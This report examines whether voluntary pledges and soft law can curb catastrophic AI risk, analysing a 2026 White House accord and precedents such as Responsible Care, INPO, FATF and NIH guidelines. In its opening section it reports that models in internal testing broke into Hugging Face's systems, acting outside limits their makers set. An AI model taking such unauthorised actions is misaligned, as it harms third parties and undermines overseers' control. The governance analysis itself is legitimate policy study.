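# Can Non-Binding Guidance Reduce Catastrophic Risk from AI as Capabilities Rise?

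## Guidance, binding rules and the cases in between

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, standards, pledges and company policies that apply to the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are a handful of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

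AI developers operate under many rules that no outsider can enforce. If a developer stopped following a pledge, a code of conduct or its own safety policy, even after years of compliance, no court or agency could act. The question here is whether such rules can lower the chance of catastrophe and keep doing so as AI systems grow more capable.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, including harm that nobody can reverse. Researchers usually trace it to two sources. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to help with an attack, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The other is loss of control, where the system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it and they cannot stop it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others have warned that humans would probably lose control permanently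 of AI that exceeded them in every respect, according to the science magazine Nautilus. President Donald Trump has called the fear of extinction a hoax. A much milder form of loss of control has already happened. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents too, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). In these incidents models acted outside the limits their makers had set, though the harm was far from mass deaths.

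As of December 2026, the rules for AI companies range from voluntary codes to binding law. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists voluntary codes from national governments and from groups of states such as the G7 and ASEAN, the work of technical standards bodies, European Union legislation on high-risk uses and general-purpose systems, and a binding Council of Europe convention from 2024. American states have added statutes, such as California's SB 53. Developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Some have made pledges to governments, such as the non-binding commitments that seven companies gave the White House in 2023, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Not all of the rules are public. The White House met the leading companies in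 August 2026 to clarify how it would treat frontier models, but it kept its rulebook private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

In this report, guidance means a rule or recommendation that no outside party can enforce with a consequence fixed in advance. A binding rule creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone enforces it. Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for norms that guide conduct without creating legal duties. Most guidance to AI companies counts as soft law, though a company's private policy is arguably not law of any kind.

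Enforcement means that an outside party detects a breach, and a consequence or a halt follows without the consent of the party in breach. A restaurant inspector who can walk in unannounced and close the kitchen enforces the hygiene rules. If she could only report what she saw, she would be monitoring the kitchen. For AI, monitoring means observing a developer's conduct or systems, with the ability to report the findings. Several AI companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside a developer rather than access for one test. This is a strong form of monitoring, but it isn't enforcement without a power to stop anything. A structural constraint, such as the speed limiter in a lorry's engine, needs no inspector or penalty because it makes breaking the rule impossible or unprofitable, whatever the constrained party wants at the time.

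### Obligation, precision and delegation

The labels "binding" and "non-binding" are too coarse for most purposes. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) instead graded agreements between states on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly its wording specifies what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how far they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, the power to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes over it. Hard law scores high on all three scales, and an arrangement that is weaker on any of them is soft law. Abbott and Snidal would therefore count a vague treaty with full legal force as soft law, but this report counts it as a binding rule.

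A rule can rank high on one scale and low on another. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but contained almost no specific targets. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were binding and specified numbers of missiles, but they gave no court the power to rule on violations. A technical standard for an electrical plug may specify every dimension to a fraction of a millimetre without obliging any manufacturer to follow it.

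Delegation can also make up for poor precision. Competition law in most countries rests on a few broad phrases about restraint of trade, and it works because courts and agencies have spent decades deciding what those phrases cover. When nobody has been given the job of interpreting a vague rule, the party subject to it decides what it means, and an outsider who suspects a breach has no definite standard to cite. Low precision therefore weakens enforcement at the first step, detecting breaches.

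### Four things people call "voluntary"

Arguments over AI pledges often go wrong on the word "voluntary", which people use for at least four different situations.

A rule is voluntary to join if nobody has to accept it, and voluntary to obey if those who accept it remain legally free to ignore it. An ordinary contract is voluntary to join but not to obey, because everybody who signs takes on a duty. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), describes a government example in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS reviews foreign investments for risks to national security and negotiates conditions with the companies involved. The law requires the resulting agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A company that dislikes the conditions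 can drop the deal, but it must meet them if it goes ahead.

A binding rule can still be unenforced or unenforceable. A rule is unenforced when an authority has the power to act on a breach but does not use it, perhaps because it lacks staff or political will. A new budget or a new official may be enough to change that. A rule is unenforceable when nobody could act on a breach. The legislature may have provided no penalty, or a breach may leave no trace outside the company, in which case a larger fine would not help.

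It matters which of the four is causing the problem, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD attended the White House meeting that produced the AI accord of September 2026 but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A law compelling them to sign would have made joining the accord compulsory but left obeying it voluntary.

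### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

That accord is the most prominent promise that the leading American developers have made together. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In the accord, "super intelligence" just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), although the term normally means AI that surpasses people in every respect. Trump prefers the term to "AI", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

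The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, fills one page and sets out four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and the alignment of models (how far their behaviour matches what their makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they are also there to keep models from hacking into other systems.
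2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of all these people and sees to the repairs.

Banks and listed companies already work under much the same scheme, on the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

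The signatories introduce the Accord's four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement" them, which does not oblige any company to do so. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, remarks that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. He is right about that sentence, since a company that built none of the four layers could still truthfully report a belief that companies should build them. "Will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Even this promise may matter less to the public than to the companies' own lawyers, because competitors who meet to agree on how they will work run a risk under antitrust law. Martin thinks one could plausibly read Trump's signature as a signal that federal enforcers would not take action.

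His reading seems too severe on one point. In the closing lines, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also reproduces, the signatories call the controls and audits critical whether or not any law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise about the four layers themselves, made on behalf of each company, and a journalist or shareholder could cite it against a company that did nothing. But the promise has no date and no measure of success. Some coverage made the document sound much firmer than it is. Republic World wrote, in its own words rather than the document's, that it "mandates" the layers and that companies "must" empower an internal team.

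The Accord, then, ranks very low on legal obligation and little higher on precision. AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted, in remarks Nautilus collected, that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure either. On delegation, National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that there is no penalty, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no certification process, no qualifications for the auditors, no standards for their independence, and no requirement to publish their findings.

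The external auditor is the nearest thing in the Accord to a third party with authority. Yet nothing in the text prevents a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Even a diligent auditor who finds a serious breach can only report it. Any further action needs the company's consent, so the arrangement falls short of enforcement at the second step. The need for consent also makes the four layers less separate than they look. If a company's leaders decide to release a model against the auditor's advice, that single decision can defeat all four, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. The independent directors are best placed to resist, but the Accord sets no requirements for how they must respond when an auditor reports a problem.

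Members of Trump's AI task force and representatives of the six companies have since agreed dates for carrying out the promise, at a meeting on 3 December 2026 reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" their board committees meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord. The dates make the promise more precise, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer is yes or no. Obligation and delegation have not changed, however. The White House statement, as CNA summarises it, attaches no consequence to a missed date, and a committee of each company's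 own board reviews its compliance.

Those who signed the Accord praised it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, Pichai called it "historic and consequential", and Zuckerberg called it "a start", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). A stronger argument for it than their praise is the endorsement of external auditors. The administration had been wary of the outside groups best able to evaluate AI models, partly because many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026), treats the endorsement as a change of position. The endorsement changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already committed to independent evaluators.

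According to the National Law Review, the Accord is mainly valuable as a draft for later law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could make the four layers compulsory and leave regulators to set standards for the auditors. Such a law might also remain relevant as AI changes, because a duty to have working controls and independent tests does not depend on how engineers build models.

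Critics focused on who defines the Accord's terms. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies get to "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne expected that self-regulation could yield "only minimal safeguards" (both quoted in MercoPress). *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the same complaint about the scope and scale of the oversight. Martin's main worry is that the Accord does not change the commercial reasons for advancing capabilities, and he doubts that a pledge can slow anyone down while those reasons remain.

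Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of generative AI, read the Accord as an agreement among the companies not to be regulated. That goes further than the text, given the line about codification, but it is closer to the politics around it. Trump said on the day that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and Common Dreams reports that he opposes legislation and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has called for voluntary commitments instead. Marcus also pointed out that the Accord contains nothing about slowing down, which is harder to explain away. Earlier in September, Amodei had argued publicly for slowing the development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for a legal requirement of transparency and outside audits. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they agreed.

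Most of this criticism is compatible with the best defence of the Accord, which is that it will make a statute easier to write. It could do that even if it obliges nobody to do anything today. It might equally give legislators a reason to delay the statute, and so far there is little evidence either way.

### Three hard cases

Japan's AI Act of 2025 is a statute that gives businesses that develop or use AI a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. The Japanese parliament attached no penalty to that duty, so officials can look into harmful cases and offer guidance and advice but have no power to punish a refusal. This makes the duty unenforceable rather than unenforced. The Act therefore meets two of the definitions, as a binding rule in form and as guidance in effect.

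A voluntary code that a law refers to is another mixed case. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can rely on it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance some other way.

A company's own safety framework looks like the clearest case of guidance, since the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Law can make it somewhat more binding. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can pursue companies over deceptive promises. But the company still writes the framework, and the law holds the company only to the version in force at the time.

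## How rules without penalties have worked in other industries

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities, biologists and governments have followed rules that nobody could enforce, some for decades, with very uneven results. American nuclear plants became much safer, but chemical companies that signed a pollution code seem to have polluted more than similar companies that did not.

### Why companies follow rules they could ignore

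One reason companies follow rules without penalties is that the rules can contain useful knowledge. A code of practice may show a factory manager how to lose less solvent, and she will follow it because solvent costs money. But this works only if the safer method is also profitable for the company and the knowledge is sound. The American Petroleum Institute, which writes safety standards for oil drilling, is also the industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) that the institute's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already reach.

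A company may also comply to protect its reputation with customers, staff and investors. This works only if outsiders can tell which companies comply, and a shared code can make that harder, as King and Lenox (2000) argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Without a code, companies respond to criticism in different ways, and observers can learn something from the differences. Once they have all signed the same code, they look alike. Careless companies then have a reason to join to hide their poor conduct (adverse selection), and members have a reason to do little after signing (moral hazard).

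Executives can put pressure on one another in private. A chief executive who learns in front of his peers that his plants are the worst in the industry has a strong reason to improve them. His peers have a reason to care if an accident at any one company would harm them all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding as one of the difficulties, since each company benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it helped earn it. Peer pressure therefore works best in a small group whose members have reliable figures on one another. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

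Funders, insurers and large customers can make compliance with non-binding rules a condition of doing business. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from a research project at Arizona State University, lists insurance cover, research grants and publication in leading journals as benefits that can depend on compliance. This works if the company needs the benefit and cannot get it elsewhere on easier terms. The provider must also check that the company follows the rules, or the company will just claim that it does.

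Courts can use a voluntary practice to decide whether a company was negligent, because judges often assess reasonable care by looking at what comparable companies do. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that AI pledges could come to matter in this way. Once developers commonly take a precaution and experts endorse it, a victim's lawyers can cite it against a company that skipped it. A court can also find a company negligent for skipping a precaution that is not yet common. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time.

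A lawsuit needs a victim who is able to sue, proof that the company's conduct caused the harm, and a company that can pay. After a catastrophe all three are doubtful, and no company could pay for a million deaths. A code can also help the defendant, because, as King and Lenox point out, a company can cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Lastly, companies may follow guidance because they expect a law. They can shape the law by showing what is practical, or they can hope to prevent it. In a Carnegie Council interview, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University gave the example of video game publishers, who set up their own rating system so that Congress would not impose one. This motive lasts only while the threat of a law is believable.

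### Responsible Care

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme for safety and the environment. It began in Canada in 1985, a year after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones.

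Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code called for ongoing reductions in waste but gave no amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study.

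King and Lenox tested the programme using the emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they divided the weight of each chemical by the amount whose accidental release requires emergency action, then added up the results. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

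Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up their improvement after 1990. Lenox attributed the overall improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). When he and King controlled for all the stable differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore weak, but they have a better case that it did not speed improvement up.

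Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. A company that found its pollution hard to cut might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In an earlier draft, they use Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but it would not directly make Dow cut emissions at a plant in Louisiana.

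Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The exact size is less certain, because in the earlier draft, which used fewer plants, most versions of the analysis showed no average effect on pollution per unit of output, and only some showed an increase. The estimate would also be wrong if companies carried cleaner techniques from one plant to another, which the two economists tried to test for. Even so, neither they nor King and Lenox found any sign that the programme reduced members' pollution.

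Membership does appear to reduce accidents, however. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The two estimates are far apart, but even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

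So the same codes, without penalties, apparently reduced accidents but not pollution. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Managers already wanted to prevent accidents, and they could use the safety codes to do it. The National Commission, drawing on other research, credited the programme's success to executives who pressed their counterparts at lagging companies during industry meetings. That explanation fits the accident figures much better than the pollution figures.

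These results describe the programme in its early form, when companies assessed their own performance. The industry responded to critics in 2002 by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

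American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Another meltdown at any plant could have ended the industry, so each utility had a direct interest in how the others ran their reactors. The best-known history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this position in its title.

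INPO inspects more strictly than many regulators do. When the National Commission described it in 2011, a team of about 20 people examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Some were permanent inspectors and others engineers on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. INPO paid its own staff industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million.

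The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reads out every site's grade. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1, a grade one former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

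Besides embarrassment, utilities face financial pressure from their insurer. They insure their plants against damage and interruptions through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose staff can look at INPO's grades. Sites with good grades pay lower premiums. A utility is legally free to leave INPO, but leaving would be expensive. It would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had ever tried, and the National Commission reports that the insurer's board would quickly discuss removing the utility's cover.

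INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it tells the NRC when it finds serious problems. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO's inspectors reported serious failings from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. They wrote and visited repeatedly, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

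King and Lenox explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care by quoting Rees, who called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that nuclear power had fewer companies, and that regulation of electricity kept them from competing hard with one another. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave figures for the improvement, which World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 the average reactor had no such shutdowns. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

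It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that nearly all the companies in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also reformed its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC together still did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the NRC had placed in its top category, found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Still, the timing of the improvement and the details of Peach Bottom make it hard to believe that INPO contributed nothing.

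### Lists and grants

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies similar pressure to governments. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to write recommendations against money laundering. The recommendations are not a treaty, and no court can order a country to follow them. Assessors from other countries publish a report on each country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF then puts countries with serious gaps on public lists, informally called the grey list and the black list. Banks elsewhere treat customers in a listed country as riskier, so they ask more questions, charge more or close accounts. In the worst cases, FATF also calls on governments to take countermeasures.

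In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) named 15 jurisdictions as uncooperative in fighting money laundering, including Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein. It added eight more the next year. FATF had no legal power over these jurisdictions, but by October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list after they passed new laws and took other steps. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so it is easier to show that the lists changed laws than that they reduced crime. A listing also puts little pressure on a government that other countries have already cut off from their banks, such as North Korea's.

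The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issues recommendations against money laundering that create no legal duty. But outsiders check whether countries comply, and banks can restrict business with those that don't, without those countries' consent. This is enforcement in practice, though not in law. FATF's example supports the claim that guidance can work without a treaty, but its recommendations relied on banks to impose consequences.

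The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, used grants in much the same way. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, the NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that sorted experiments by risk and set laboratory precautions for each class. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all its work of this kind, including privately funded projects.

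The NIH could withdraw funding from researchers who broke its recombinant DNA guidelines, so grant holders faced a penalty that everybody knew in advance. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost part of his NIH funding after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines, although many chose to comply. Some local governments made compliance a legal requirement, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, in 1977.

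No epidemic followed, but the guidelines may have done little to prevent one. Biologists soon concluded that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s. The case does show that a profession can accept burdensome precautions before any accident, at least when its members depend on one funder.

### From voluntary practice to law

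Wildeford describes voluntary rules as a normal stage on the way to binding ones, and aviation is his main example. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, he writes, and the Federal Aviation Administration later based formal regulations on them. He sees AI companies at an earlier stage of the same process. A company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then get several companies to make broader pledges. Practices that prove workable become the industry norm, and legislators can make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. In the meantime, legislators don't have to write detailed laws about a technology that isn't yet well understood.

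Aviation became safer. In the 1950s the United States had 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year, according to the National Commission. By 1991 there were four or five, although airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights. But Wildeford's history leaves out that Congress required federal licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926, when commercial airlines barely existed. Much of the industry supported the law because passengers were afraid to fly. Voluntary practice and binding rules developed together, so aviation is poor evidence that a long voluntary period is enough on its own.

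Regulators can also write weak voluntary standards into law. The Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had long adopted the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practices as regulations. When BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on cementing a well or testing the cement. The institute had also spent years persuading regulators not to require companies to have a complete safety management system. The department announced such a requirement only after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain had introduced its version.

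California's SB 53 has already moved AI partway along the path Wildeford describes by requiring large developers to have safety frameworks. As with oil, the law starts from whatever the companies have written. Wildeford doubts that the usual pace will be fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems have often gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years.

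### Soft law for AI

Most early guidance on AI came with no stated way to enforce it. Gutierrez and his colleague Gary Marchant, a law professor, collected 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Only about 30% publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, they report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

Even that figure makes the programmes look stricter than they were, because it includes internal measures such as staff training, a committee or a budget, which leave the organisation to supervise itself. Outside verification is only one of the measures counted. According to *Soft law 2.0*, 79% of the programmes were statements of principle or recommendations and strategies. Certification schemes and other formal voluntary programmes made up 2.5%, and moratoriums or bans 1.9%. But the paper recorded what a programme's sponsors said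 in public, so a few programmes may have had better mechanisms than they advertised.

The survey ends three years before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the programmes had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it is a poor guide to how frontier developers behave now. It is more useful as a record of the rules people tend to write when they are free to choose them. Gutierrez and Marchant's project also commissioned histories of soft law in biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology. Marchant summed up the record for the Carnegie Council as "really mixed", with some successes and many failures. Gutierrez found that the successes had one of three incentives behind them: a government's readiness to legislate if companies ignored its guidance, an industry's wish to avoid legislation, or a benefit to the companies themselves, such as protection against lawsuits.

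### Which conditions frontier AI shares

King later drew a similar conclusion from his research on several industries. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. INPO and FATF fit this description, but Responsible Care did not before 2002.

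Two other voluntary schemes failed in America. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of a fall in the housing market. Electricity companies had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, in place of regulation blocked by political opposition. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

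Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). There are only a few companies, their senior engineers understand one another's work, and a disaster at one could provoke a backlash from the public and the government against all of them. The companies could afford a well-staffed inspectorate many times over. They could also pay inspectors more than any government would, which matters because expertise is at least as scarce in AI as it was in nuclear power.

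AI developers lack most of what supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a nuclear plant. When the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill considered whether oil companies could copy INPO, it counted the need for federal approval to drill offshore as a point in favour. No American statute requires a licence to train a frontier model. Nuclear utilities also depended on a mutual insurer that saw their safety grades and might drop them for a bad one, and AI developers have no such insurer. AI developers are also close competitors, which nuclear utilities were not, so a company that helps a careless rival to improve may be helping it to win customers.

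AI also lacks an agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe, which makes it difficult to grade companies in front of their peers or to set an insurance premium. In nuclear power, inspectors can compare plants by counting a reactor's automatic shutdowns and measuring the radiation its workers receive.

The White House Accord looks weak compared with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because the Accord's auditors report to the audited company's own board, which leaves out everyone with a reason to object. INPO's findings were also secret, but rival executives, an insurer and a regulator all had some access to them, and each could act against a company based on what they learned.

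The split in the Responsible Care results suggests that guidance may work better where companies bear the losses themselves. An AI company loses valuable property if thieves copy its model, and its operations suffer if an AI agent damages its computers, so good advice on preventing these harms may spread without much pressure. The company loses less, at least directly, when a customer uses its model to harm strangers, so preventing misuse is more like reducing the chemical industry's emissions. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits narrow this difference, but they did not do enough to protect the neighbours of chemical plants.

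### The objection from survivable accidents

These industries had accidents, and people survived to learn from them. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. The chemical industry started Responsible Care after Bhopal, and the nuclear industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to causes other than combat about every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy set up a new safety system within 54 days, and by 2011 it had lost no submarine certified under that system. If the first serious AI accident kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it, so the experience of these industries offers little comfort in that case.

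Defenders of voluntary rules can answer that an industry can reform without first suffering a catastrophe. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry into reform although the damage stayed largely inside the plant. INPO learns from much smaller events and posts the lessons for every utility, with the site's name removed. AI developers have also had small accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The biologists at Asilomar acted before any accident had happened.

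An industry can learn without a catastrophe, but it can also fail to act on warnings, as the oil industry did. Companies in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which they lost control of a well. Each was a smaller version of the 2010 Macondo blowout, yet the American Petroleum Institute resisted stricter rules for much of that time. People also tend to apply the lessons of an accident too narrowly. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, Congress and the oil companies made tankers safer, but the National Commission found that they did too little to apply the lesson to deepwater drilling.

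The value of small AI accidents therefore depends on the type of danger. Developers can learn a lot about containing models from one that breaks into another company's servers, provided the company reports what happened. They learn much less from it about the misuse of a model to make a biological weapon, where the first successful attempt could itself be catastrophic.

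## The argument that voluntary rules fail under competition

Some critics think guidance will fail for frontier AI, however sincere the companies are, because a company that takes costly precautions can lose to a rival that does not. In 2024, after 16 technology companies had made new safety promises at a summit in Seoul, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* described company safety frameworks as "voluntary and unenforceable" and warned that the pursuit of profit could erode them. It still counted them as one useful layer of defence among several. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other organisations made a similar case in a letter to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, two weeks before the White House Accord. They called for binding government standards because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. In *The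 Tragedy of AI Governance*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued more broadly that the companies have the most power to restrain AI and the least interest in doing so, while those who most want restraint have little power.

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Precaution costs a company time and money.
2. A rival that skips the precaution gains by it.
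3. Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on people outside the company.
4. Courts cannot collect damages on that scale, or they award them too late.
5. Guidance changes none of these payoffs.

If all five are true, a company that follows its commercial interest will drop a costly precaution once competition is fierce enough, and a company that keeps it will fall behind.

### Objections to the premises

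The first premise only has to hold for some important precautions, so it can be true even if others pay for themselves, as accident prevention apparently did for the chemical companies in Responsible Care. In Seoul, the companies made a promise that could require them to halt development or deployment if they could not reduce a severe risk enough. A halt brings in no revenue and gives rivals time to catch up.

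The second premise is more open to dispute. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of mathematical models of society, criticises race models for focusing on winner-takes-all contests. Several companies can sell good AI models at once. Users and regulators can influence how developers design them, and developers can cooperate on safety tests or promise to share extraordinary profits.

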